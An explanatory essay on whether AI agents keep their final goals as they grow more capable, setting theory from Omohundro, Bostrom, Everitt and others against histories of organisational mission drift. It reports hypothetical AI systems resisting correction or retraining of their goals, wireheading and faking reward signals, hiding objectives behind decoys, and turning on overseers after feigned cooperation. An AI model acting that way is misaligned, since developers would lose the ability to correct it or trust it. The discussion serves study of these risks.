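# Whether final goals persist as agents grow more capable, and what the history of organisations' missions shows

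## What does it mean for a final goal or a mission to persist?

In AI theory, goal persistence is the tendency of an agent to keep the same final goals as it grows more capable. The idea goes back at least to 2008, when Stephen Omohundro published two papers on the "basic drives" he expected in advanced AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named one part of it *goal-content integrity*, the claim that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

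Advanced AI systems are too new to have much of a history, but organisations have a long one. Companies, charities, churches and states also pursue goals, and some have grown from a handful of people to many thousands. Sociologists have recorded what happened to their *missions*, the purposes for which people founded them. Some missions faded, some became more rigid with age, and new ends replaced others. Comparing that record with the theory requires a clear definition of what counts as keeping a goal.

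### Agents, goals and utility functions

List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent broadly enough to cover people, organisations and machines. An agent has beliefs, which are internal states that represent how things are, and goals, which are internal states that encode how it would like things to be. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. In List's example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. A company can meet these conditions even while its members disagree about its direction. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't meet them, because treating them as a single agent explains nothing about what they do.

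If Anna wants tea for its own sake, drinking tea is a *final goal*. Going to the kitchen and boiling water are *instrumental goals*, which she pursues only because they help her get tea. If she learns that the cupboard is empty, she goes to the shop instead of the kitchen, but her final goal hasn't changed. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restricts goal-content integrity to final goals because an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats this flexibility, the way a goal combines with new knowledge to guide behaviour, as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directedness.

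A *utility function* is a rule that assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose Anna assigns 10 to tea, 6 to coffee and 0 to an empty cup. Her kettle works half the time, and if it fails she has no time left to make coffee. Trying for tea is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, less than the 6 for coffee, so she makes coffee. She then repairs the kettle so that it works nine times in ten, which raises the value of trying for tea to 9, and she switches to tea. Her utility function is the same, but she has made a *capability gain*, an increase in what she can achieve. A neighbour who saw only the cups might wrongly conclude that her tastes had changed. Agents will often change their behaviour in this way as they grow more capable, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence of a change in goals.

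Not every agent has a utility function. If Anna preferred tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, no scores for the three drinks could match her preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) looked for such cycles in 20 language models. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks and then start work on the one it picked. Cycles became rarer as the models' general capability rose, so a utility function describes the more capable models better than the less capable ones.

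### Who controls the change

An agent can become more capable by several routes, and it matters who is in charge of each.

The most familiar way for present AI systems to become more capable is further training by others. Developers adjust a model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output, so that it scores better on tasks they have chosen. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) imagines a system called Agent-3 whose developers keep adding training to old models and rarely start from scratch. The developers control this process, and the model influences it at most indirectly, through its behaviour in training. But controlling the process doesn't guarantee control over the resulting goals. A cookery school might teach Anna to make far better tea and unintentionally leave her caring mainly about her marks.

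In *self-modification*, the agent changes its own code, weights or way of deciding. Bostrom imagines software agents that download skills and rework their own cognitive architecture. The agent's present goals guide such changes, and the case for goal-content integrity applies most directly to them. Anna has an obvious reason to refuse a pill that would sharpen her palate but make her indifferent to tea.

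An agent can also build a *successor*, a later agent that carries on its work. The builder chooses the successor's goals as far as its skill allows, and the successor then acts on its own. The builder may share control over the successor's design with others. In Kokotajlo's scenario, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do AI research inside the company that owns them, so both the copies and their human employers help shape the next agent.

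Organisations mostly grow by adding members. Managers control each appointment, but sometimes nobody controls the resulting mix of staff. Kokotajlo imagines a firm that grows tenfold, with almost all the new jobs in areas such as product management, government affairs, communications and law. Nobody rewrites the mission, but the firm gains momentum towards making products and money, and unusual ideas for serving the mission rarely make progress.

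It can also be hard to tell whether a successor or copy is still the same agent. Bostrom suggests that software agents able to copy themselves and swap memories might be better told apart by their final values than by their bodies or personalities. That may be a sensible way to count agents, but it would make persistence true by definition, since a successor with new goals would count as a different agent. Testing whether goals persist therefore requires another way to trace the agent, such as the institutional continuity of an organisation or the chain of training and construction linking one AI system to the next.

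### Stated, represented and behavioural goals

"The goal persisted" can mean three things, one for each sense of "goal" that Kokotajlo distinguishes. An agent's *stated* goals are what it says it aims at. Its *represented* goals are the standards it uses to judge options when it deliberates. Its *behavioural* goals are what its conduct is best described as aiming at. Anna may tell her guests that she lives for tea, and rank tea first whenever she stops to think, yet drink coffee most mornings because she is in a hurry and does not stop to think.

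Stated goals are the easiest to observe and the least reliable. Economists have long distinguished the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models and notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on the way researchers ask the question. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers create the gap deliberately. They give a model a hidden objective in its instructions, let it pursue that objective under cover of an ordinary task, and then question it about its aims. In a harder version, they also give the model a harmless decoy objective to cite if it inadvertently reveals that it had a second aim. Such an agent could keep stating the same goal indefinitely while pursuing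 a different one.

Behaviour is harder to fake, and it can reveal goals that nobody announced. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 of their models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. They estimated that the models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about six times in seven. But the same behaviour usually fits more than one goal. Kokotajlo describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese somewhere in the top right. When they put it elsewhere, the network went past it to the top-right corner. The better explanation is that the network never had the goal of finding cheese, and that the training mazes could not have shown this. An observer who had assumed it did have that goal would wrongly conclude that the goal had not persisted.

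The remaining kind, represented goals, seem like real goals but are the hardest to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds faults both in inferring goals from behaviour and in probing for them inside a model. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because ascribing a goal to a system only reports how well a formal model fits it. List is more of a realist. He argues that if we cannot explain what an entity does without treating it as an agent, we have provisional grounds for believing that it is one. We can probably compare organisations with AI systems on either view, provided we apply the same test for goals before and after. If we take a charity's goal from its founding charter and then, fifty years later, from its budget, we may mistake a difference that always existed between its charter and its spending for a change in its goal.

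Represented goals can also keep their wording but lose their content. Kokotajlo's example is a system whose written instructions require it always to be honest, while its training rewards finishing tasks quickly and pleasing whoever rates the results. The system may keep consulting the rule but gradually read it more loosely, until it allows misleading statements that are literally true. The goal has then persisted in the stated sense but not in the behavioural sense. Whether it has persisted in the represented sense depends on whether one counts the word "honest" or what the word originally meant.

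### Official and operative goals

Sociologists faced the same problem with organisations decades earlier. In 1961 Charles Perrow separated an organisation's *official goals* from its *operative goals*. OpenStax's *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements* defines official goals as the general aims in an organisation's charter, annual report and public statements. Operative goals are the ends the organisation actually pursues through its policies. Perrow considered official goals "purposely vague and general", as quoted in *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions* (Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson, 2014). *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) gives a political example. A candidate who declares that all Americans have a right to health care offends almost nobody. The operative version of that goal has to specify where the money will come from and which other aims will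 go unfunded, and it loses votes.

Official goals give an organisation legitimacy, while operative goals direct employees and supply the criteria for decisions, according to UNC's *SOCI110 Module 2*, a set of university course notes. An organisation therefore has good reason to keep its official goals even when its operative goals change. Perrow found roughly this in a general hospital, a case he summarises in *Organizations*, by Blau, Perrow and colleagues. As control of the hospital passed from trustees to doctors and then to administrators, its official statements changed only gradually. But the hospital went from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class Jews and gentiles, gave more weight to research relative to teaching, and began to compete with non-Jewish hospitals, which it had previously avoided doing.

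Official goals are roughly the same as stated goals, and operative goals are close to behavioural ones, but represented goals have no equally close counterpart. Kokotajlo counts a company's mission statement among its represented goals because managers cite it when they justify decisions. Perrow's account suggests that it belongs there only if people in meetings actually use it to choose between options, and that minutes and budgets are better evidence of this than the statement itself.

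A change in the official wording is also weak evidence that the mission has changed. Koch and colleagues followed nonprofit organisations in Minneapolis and St Paul over nine years and found that the mission statements of the organisations a nonprofit had ties with helped to predict later changes in its own. Some rewording may therefore reflect those ties more than any decision about the organisation's purpose.

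### Erosion, displacement, succession and hardening

A mission can change in several ways. In *mission erosion*, which much of the literature calls "mission drift", the mission counts for steadily less in decisions though everyone still professes it. Koch and colleagues cite programmes for the blind that came to focus on "employable" blind adults, who appealed more to donors. In *goal displacement*, another goal, such as survival, revenue or following the rules, replaces the mission. The Townsend organisation, an American movement that campaigned for older people, turned from political action to recreation, and its members' fellowship became its purpose.

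In *goal succession*, an organisation openly replaces a mission it has achieved or dropped. President Franklin D. Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to fight polio. A vaccine that the foundation had funded was licensed on 12 April 1955, and on 22 July 1958 the foundation's president announced a new mission, preventing birth defects. According to the organisation's own history, published under its present name, March of Dimes, he had been preparing the move for five years, so he started before the vaccine was licensed.

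In *hardening*, by contrast, a mission becomes more resistant to change over time. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union won national prohibition in the United States and then lost it. It could have returned to the broader welfare work of its earlier years, but it kept to temperance. Perrow judged that it was dying because it valued ideological purity more than growth or even survival.

These labels are less firm than they look, because one can nearly always redescribe an end as a means to something else. Perrow illustrates this with the polio foundation. The change in 1958 was a succession if the foundation's goal was to defeat polio, but only a change of means if its goal was to research disease, to keep the organisation alive, or to keep its executives in prestigious positions. Almost any mission persists if it is described generally enough. A claim that a mission persisted is therefore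 informative only if it uses a description fixed in advance, preferably one specific enough that the organisation could have failed to meet it.

Whether persistence is good depends on the goal. If designers managed to give a very capable AI system the final goal of promoting human welfare, they would want that goal to survive every later improvement. In a system built to calculate the decimals of pi, the same persistence would be a disaster. Bostrom argues that such a system would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove threats to itself and its goals, possibly including the people who might want to correct it. It could also cooperate for years and then turn on people once it expected to do better that way, without any change in its final goal. The stakes are lower for organisations, but keeping to the original mission is not always good for them either. Within a few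 years of the vaccine, American polio cases had fallen from tens of thousands a year to a handful, and a foundation with 3,100 local chapters would have had very little to do if it had held strictly to its original mission.

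## Why would a capable agent protect its final goals?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this tendency a "drive", meaning something that such systems will do unless their designers explicitly counteract it.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) explains the reasoning with a chess-playing robot. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, it will play better for the rest of its existence. But if the same change subtly alters its goals, it may behave badly for just as long, as judged by its current goals. Omohundro therefore expected such a robot to study itself in detail before changing its own code. He also expected it to state its goals explicitly, since its designers might have left them buried in a complicated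 algorithm, so that later versions would keep serving them. His example of what could go wrong is an agent that loves books. A random mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, might give it the goal of burning them, and it would then work against its original goal.

Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that an agent may struggle to resist. People normally fill in their tax returns because failing to would get in the way of many of their other aims, not because they have a drive to do it. In his account, an agent could have the same kind of reason to preserve its final goals, which he called goal-content integrity, whether it wanted to promote human welfare or to count the grains of sand on a beach. He thought this was more fundamental than survival for software agents. A program that can copy itself exactly loses little when someone deletes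 one copy, as long as the others have the same goals. But if every copy survived and acquired new goals, nothing would be left working towards the old ones.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) illustrate the argument by imagining that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want to kill people, so if he knows what the pill does, he will probably refuse it. They conclude that most utility functions should be stable in the same way, provided that the AI system can correctly predict the results of modifying itself. They therefore think designers should look for a system that prefers to be friendly, because it would want to stay that way, rather than try to restrain a system by adding a conscience that works against its preferences.

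Gandhi refuses the pill because he cares now about the people he would kill after taking it. He would refuse even if he expected to enjoy the murders and be glad that he had taken the pill.

### The premises

Bostrom states only one premise, that keeping a goal makes achieving it more likely. That alone doesn't get us to an agent that protects its goals. In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

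1. The agent has a determinate final goal, and that goal covers the future as well as the present.
2. The agent will achieve more of this goal if it still has the goal later than if a modification replaces it.
3. The agent judges possible futures by the goal it has now, and acts on that judgement.
4. The agent foresees what the modification would do.
5. The agent can influence whether the modification happens.
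6. Therefore the agent has a reason to prevent the modification, and will do so unless something outweighs that reason.

In the Gandhi story, his refusal to take the pill depends on unstated premises. If he mistakes the pill for a headache tablet, his horror of killing won't stop him from taking it, because he doesn't foresee its effect. If someone stirs it into his food, he has no chance to refuse. And if he cared only about what happens today, he would have no objection to a pill that took effect tomorrow.

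The argument also requires an agent to have a determinate goal, which is easy to miss in the Gandhi example because his opposition to killing is so settled. Many agents are vaguer or less consistent about what they want. Omohundro thought that capable agents would correct this. He relied on a theorem from economics that an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Someone who prefers city A to B, B to C, and C to A will keep driving from one to the next, using up time and energy without ever becoming better off by their own standards. Competitors in markets and in evolution put pressure on an agent to fix only the inconsistencies they happen to find. A self-improving system could search for all its own weaknesses in advance, and Omohundro expected it to remove them if doing so didn't take too many resources.

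Bostrom was less confident that this pressure is general. He noted that an agent has little to lose from inconsistent beliefs if it never bets or doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker. It may even gain, because consistency takes effort. The same is presumably true of circular preferences that nobody can exploit. Consistency also wouldn't make an agent care about the future. A chess program could have consistent preferences about its next move and none about what happens afterwards. So the theorem gives some reason to expect capable agents to have determinate goals, but it doesn't show that those goals will cover the future.

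Capability helps an agent foresee and influence changes to its goals. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, and an agent that understands its own code should be better at predicting and blocking changes to it. Checking that a complicated successor has the intended goal may still be very hard. But intelligence in Bostrom's sense, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, doesn't determine whether an agent should judge the future by the goal it has now or the one it will have then. The two methods can give opposite answers, and whether rationality settles the choice between them is a separate question.

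### Scoring the future by present and by later goals

Imagine an AI system whose final goal is to make paperclips. It is deciding whether to change that goal to making stamps instead. If it keeps its goal, it expects to make 1,000 paperclips. If it changes its goal, it expects to make 10 paperclips before the change takes effect and 5,000 stamps afterwards.

| Choice | Paperclips | Stamps | Score by its present goal | Score by the goal it will then have |
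|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Change to the stamp goal | 10 | 5,000 | 10 | 5,000 |

If the system judges both outcomes by its present goal, stamps are worth nothing, however many there are, so keeping the goal wins by 1,000 paperclips to 10. If it judges each outcome by the goal it would then have, changing the goal wins by 5,000 points to 1,000, because the stamps now count and the lost paperclips don't. Both methods use the same forecasts, and neither contains an arithmetic error. Only the second has to compare satisfaction across different goals, because the first counts paperclips on both sides, and the second's score of one point per stamp is arbitrary.

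Even a system that judges outcomes by its present goal won't always protect that goal. Suppose that an upgrade would double its output from 1,000 paperclips to 2,000, but has a probability *p* of turning it into a stamp maker that makes only 10 paperclips. The upgrade then yields 2,000(1 − *p*) + 10*p* paperclips on average, which is more than 1,000 whenever *p* is below about 0.503. A system that only maximised the expected number of paperclips would therefore accept a 50% chance of losing that goal. It would even give up the goal deliberately if doing so produced more paperclips. Bostrom describes some situations in which an agent could benefit from changing its goals, for example by winning a partner's trust.

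### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out the difference between present and later goals mathematically. In their model, an agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation from its environment. The *history*, *h*, is the record of all actions and observations so far. A *policy*, π, is a rule that selects an action for any history. A *utility function*, *u*, gives each history a score between 0 and 1.

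The agent adds up its scores over an endless series of steps, but it gives less weight to later ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls. If γ is 0.99, a score ten steps away counts for about 90 per cent of its full value. If γ is 0.5, it counts for about 0.1 per cent. An agent with the lower γ has a goal that covers the future, but it would give up very little now to protect that goal.

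Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by splitting each action into something the agent does in the world and its choice of policy or utility function for the next step. An agent that doesn't modify itself chooses the one it already has. The researchers deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make essentially any change to itself at any time. An agent that avoids harmful changes even under those conditions should also avoid them when it has fewer opportunities.

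Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. A policy covers every possible history, including those in which a chess program has lost many games, so the program can learn from its defeats and change its moves without changing its policy.

The paper defines three kinds of agent by how each calculates *Q*(*h*, *a*), the value of taking action *a* after history *h*. For all three, *Q* is the score for the next step plus the discounted value, *V*, of everything after it. Below, *h*′ is the history once the agent has acted and received the next observation, and E is the average over possible observations, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. The subscript *t* marks the present step and *t* + 1 the next.

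A *hedonistic* agent wants each future moment to score highly by the utility function it will have at that moment. It calculates

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*ₜ₊₁(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′)]

A hedonistic agent scores the result of its action with *u*ₜ₊₁, the utility function it has just chosen for the next step, and *V* treats all later steps the same way. The paper proves that such an agent can do no better than adopt a utility function that always returns 1. Its total value is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. A paperclip maker of this kind wouldn't merely switch to making stamps, because it could choose a goal that every outcome fully satisfies.

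Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that communicates through a text interface. Its designers want it to search for good moves, but it discovers a bug and submits, in place of a move, a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. From then on it might not care whether anyone switched it off. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores, and would try to stop anyone from restoring the old utility function. It would then be defending a replacement for a goal it had given up without resistance. They don't establish when each outcome would occur.

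An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function but overlooks the effect of self-modification on its later actions:

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ*V*ₜ(*h*′, πₜ)]

*V*ₜ scores all later steps with the agent's present utility function, and πₜ is the policy the agent assumes will choose its later actions. The theorem here is that self-modification makes no difference to the value the agent calculates, so it ranks two policies equally if they differ only in one change the agent makes to itself. An ignorant paperclip maker would forecast 1,000 paperclips whether it changed its goal or not. It has no reason to switch to making stamps, but it also has no reason to avoid the switch, which would leave it with 10 paperclips, so it might switch by accident. Designers could easily build such an agent if they assumed that its actions affect only the outside world. An agent that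 knows about self-modification could also behave like this if its value function did not use that knowledge.

A *realistic* agent scores the future by its present utility function and also takes account of how the modification will change its behaviour:

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ*V*ₜ(*h*′, πₜ₊₁)]

This formula differs from the ignorant agent's only in replacing πₜ with πₜ₊₁, the policy the agent will actually have after the action. A realistic paperclip maker sees that it would produce only 10 paperclips as a stamp maker, so it keeps its goal. A realistic chess program could find the same bug in its interface and leave it alone, because a version of itself that assigned a utility of 1 to every move would win fewer games.

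Under the theorem on realistic agents, if the agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, *u*₁, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by *u*₁. To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would respond to some observation with a worse action than the original policy would choose. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so the new policy has a lower expected value than the original, and the agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies at the next step.

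Hibbard had proved a weaker result in 2012, that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification. This is also true of ignorant agents, which can act optimally if they happen not to modify themselves. Everitt and colleagues showed that all of a realistic agent's optimal policies are safe in this sense, so the result holds however the agent chooses between options of equal value.

They also concede that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents score well by *u*₁. Such agents aim at *u*₁ and correctly predict how their modifications will affect it. The theorems are still useful because together they show how small the difference is between an agent that protects its goal and one that doesn't. The definitions don't make the hedonistic agent less intelligent than the realistic one. It could make equally good predictions, but it uses a later utility function to evaluate them.

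### What a realistic agent would and wouldn't protect

Realistic agents can still change themselves, for instance by rewriting their code to reach the same decisions faster. Everitt and colleagues consider it an advantage of their approach that the utility function doesn't have to punish self-modification, since it would be hard to write a rule that allowed only the useful changes. The theorem covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so the agent could adopt a policy that would act badly in situations its own choices rule out.

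More surprisingly, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps its original goal as a *represented* goal, the standard it uses when it deliberates. As the paper points out, one can take almost any policy and write a utility function that gives the highest possible score for following it. A realistic chess program could therefore replace the goal of winning with the goal of making whatever moves its best winning policy prescribes. The theorem permits this change because the program would play the same moves as before, so its behaviour would serve the original goal equally well.

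An agent can also keep its goal and still not do what its designers wanted. The chess program in the paper has the goal of maximising the reward it receives, and its designers hope it will do this by winning. Even a realistic version might alter the chessboard program so that it reported high rewards for lost games. That would change the chess program's observations but not its utility function, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Omohundro discusses a similar case, in which a robot counts its victories in an internal register. If its goal is to maximise that number, it can increase the number directly instead of playing chess. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

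If the designers choose the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of realistic agents, along with two others that involve learning. Some designers would like an AI system to start with a provisional utility function and improve it by studying what people value. If improving it means replacing one utility function with another, a realistic agent has an incentive to make itself stop learning. It may also stop exploring its surroundings, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected score.

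Yudkowsky and colleagues saw the same danger on a larger scale. They wrote that an AI system with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They also thought that most random changes to values would be worse than no change. They suggested giving the system a goal that already allows for moral progress, such as doing what people would ask of it if they knew everything it knows. Its behaviour could then change as it learned more about what people would want, while its final goal stayed the same.

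### A claim about agents of a certain kind

Everitt and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's drive to preserve goals is effective only if the agent can anticipate the consequences of self-modification and judges the future by its current utility function. Those are two of the argument's unstated premises. They assume the other two in their model, where every agent can choose its own next version and has a precise utility function that covers the whole future. They also assume that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it, and they describe relaxing this assumption as an important next step. They leave out changes that someone else makes to the agent, such as further training by its developers.

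The argument supports the claim that if an agent has a definite goal for the future, judges its options by that goal, foresees what a modification would do and can affect whether it happens, then it has a reason to prevent modifications that would make it achieve less of the goal. This claim holds for a very wide range of goals, but the argument doesn't establish how many real agents meet the conditions.

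Omohundro expected self-improvement to push almost any sufficiently powerful system towards meeting the conditions under which an agent protects its goals. Everitt and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They associate the incentive to change one's own goals with *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and they note that researchers have built many general AI systems around it. Designers who use it without thinking about self-modification might end up with hedonistic agents, which have that incentive, instead of realistic ones, which protect their current goals.

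Showing that some actual agents lost their goals isn't enough to refute a conditional claim. A charity whose mission fades unnoticed didn't foresee the change, like the Gandhi who mistakes the pill for a headache tablet. It is more interesting when a charity's trustees see the change coming, could stop it and let it happen anyway. Either they thought the change would serve the mission, or they weren't using the mission to judge the future.

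## Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Trustees who knowingly let their charity's mission fade when they could stop it seem to be making a mistake by their own standards, though some philosophers doubt that they must be. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can knowingly give up a goal without failing at the kind of rationality Bostrom's argument relies on. Other critics accept his account of rationality but think a rational agent could still have good reasons to change its goals.

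### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler separate *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. If Anna wants tea and puts the kettle on, she is means-rational whether or not tea is worth wanting. Bostrom wants his argument to cover agents with almost any final goal, including pointless ones, so he can only appeal to means-rationality. An ends-rational agent could drop a goal if it found no good reason to pursue it.

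If Anna intends to make tea and believes that she has to boil water for it, but doesn't intend to boil any, she is being irrational. Philosophers disagree about what rationality requires of her. On the *narrow-scope* reading, she must intend to boil water because she intends to make tea. On the *wide-scope* reading, rationality only forbids her combination of intentions and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways out of it. Anna can intend to boil water, give up on tea, or stop believing that tea needs boiling water. Changing the belief seems less rational than the other two, and some philosophers also consider giving up on tea less rational than intending to boil water. But on the wide-scope reading, giving up on tea is enough to make Anna coherent.

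The timing problem arises when an agent loses a goal partway through pursuing it. In one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. On the first day she can press a button that preserves this goal. She knows that if she doesn't press it, she will have lost the goal by the second day and will never finish the wall. She works towards her goal by painting all day, but doesn't press the button. On the second day she does no painting, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she wants. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is never means-irrational.

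The obvious reply is that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses. It doesn't matter that she will feel no disappointment later. An agent is means-irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, and on the first day keeping the goal is a necessary means to a blue wall.

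Southan and colleagues call this the "delay objection". They accept that an agent normally makes a mistake if it does something now that will leave it without the means it needs later, as Marian would if she threw away her brushes on the first evening. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. Without her brushes, Marian would wake up still wanting a blue wall but unable to paint it. If she gave up the goal instead, she would no longer want a blue wall when she woke, so there would never be a time when she both had the goal and had failed to achieve it.

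The wide-scope reading alone doesn't show that Marian is rational. It allows her to drop the goal and then ignore the button, but she ignores the button while she still wants the wall to be blue. The reading forbids this if pressing the button counts as a necessary means, which depends on what she wants. Some goals matter to an agent only while it has them. If Anna craves a slice of cake and the craving passes overnight, she has lost nothing by not eating one, and she had no reason to keep the craving. Marian might want a blue wall in the same way. But if she wants the wall to be blue whether or not she goes on wanting it, then on the first day she should count a future with a half-painted wall as a failure, even if she will be content in it. For such unconditional goals, the reply looks stronger than the exception. Bostrom had goals like these in mind, since a paperclip maximiser wants there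 to be paperclips, whatever it may want later.

Southan and colleagues offer an explanation for why Gandhi's refusal of the murder pill seems so clearly right. Gandhi believes that killing is wrong, which gives him a moral reason to refuse, but Bostrom's argument can't assume that every agent has moral reasons. People may also be worse off if they lose some of their goals, which would give them a second reason to keep those goals. An AI system with no moral beliefs and no wellbeing would have neither reason, so our confidence about Gandhi may not carry over to it.

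It may also be a mistake to judge Marian's rationality one moment at a time. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A person who wants to write a book can reasonably take any particular day off, but has acted irrationally if they take so many days off that they have no book after ten years. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could have been rational at every moment and still have acted irrationally over the two days. The parallel is imperfect because the would-be author still wants the book at the end, while Marian no longer wants the wall.

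Even if Southan and colleagues are right, it follows only that means-rationality permits agents to drop their goals, not that they will. Southan calls the paper's target "narrow" and accepts that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals. For example, people mostly care about the future in a way that leads them to protect what they value, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI systems that don't do the same. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it assumes more than Omohundro and Bostrom might like, because they hoped to predict the behaviour of AI systems even if those systems were nothing like us.

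What rationality requires may matter less than it seems for predicting whether agents will keep their goals. Bostrom warned that a system could be very powerful without meeting demanding philosophical standards of rationality. A realistic agent, as Everitt and colleagues define it, would protect its goal because it compares futures by that goal, whether or not failing to protect it would be irrational. Even a tendency to preserve goals would be enough to worry about. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent's choices towards preserving its basic desires, even if those desires are picked at random. Southan and colleagues could accept such a bias, since they deny only that an agent which drops a goal must have made an error.

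### When giving up a goal serves it

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal will sometimes do best by changing it, and Bostrom lists four kinds of case. If potential partners can see what an agent wants, it could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, let them verify this, and win deals they would otherwise refuse. It may also have reason to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about its goals. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Finally, goals take up memory and processing time, so an agent may delete any part of them that is very unlikely to affect a decision.

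Omohundro had already described similar exceptions. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, quote one in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge. Taking revenge after an attack uses up resources, but enemies who believe that the agent wants revenge may not attack.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a much harsher bargain. A more powerful AI system that aims to preserve ecosystems kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and demands that it adopt the same goal. The captor can read the maximiser's source code, so lying is useless. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the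 size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

The result depends on how the maximiser makes decisions. Häggström notes that it gives in to blackmail under causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about, and under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would be evidence for. It seems not to give in under functional decision theory, which is newer and more controversial. Roughly, this theory tells an agent to choose as though it were deciding what its decision procedure does in every case, including when others predict what it will do. If blackmailers can foresee that an agent will refuse, they have less reason to threaten it, so a capable agent might protect its goals better by becoming one that nobody tries to blackmail.

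Miller and colleagues expect three conditions to cover most cases in which an AI system would want to change its utility function: the system expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. Their example is a two-stage game with Alice, who can play nice or mean.

An example with invented numbers shows how changing its goal can help the system achieve its original one. Suppose that the system makes 100 paperclips if Alice is nice and 10 if she is mean. It promises her a reward of 20 paperclips for being nice, and she will be nice only if she expects to get it. But once she has been nice, giving her the reward would reduce the system's total from 100 to 80, so it will break its promise. Alice foresees this and is mean, and the system gets 10. Now suppose that it visibly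 alters its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 paperclips. Breaking the promise would then score 100 − 50 = 50, while keeping it would score 80. Alice can see that the system will keep its promise, so she is nice, and the system ends up with 80 paperclips instead of 10.

A reputation for honesty can sometimes serve the same purpose without any change of goal. However, Miller and colleagues think reputations would be weaker if agents could rewrite their own goals. A system that had cheated could win back trust by altering itself again, so it would have less to lose by cheating, and others would know this.

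They also argue that the pressure on an agent to change its goals depends on how powerful the agents around it are. They expect a system far more powerful than all the others to keep its goals, because it doesn't need to worry about how they treat it. A system with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes. Among many equals, where doing slightly worse than the others means not surviving, they expect a system to abandon almost all of its original utility function in favour of one that makes others treat it well. The surviving systems might then end up with nearly the same goals. If this is right, becoming more capable makes an agent more likely to keep its goals only if it improves more than its rivals do. When they all improve together, the pressure could stay the same or grow.

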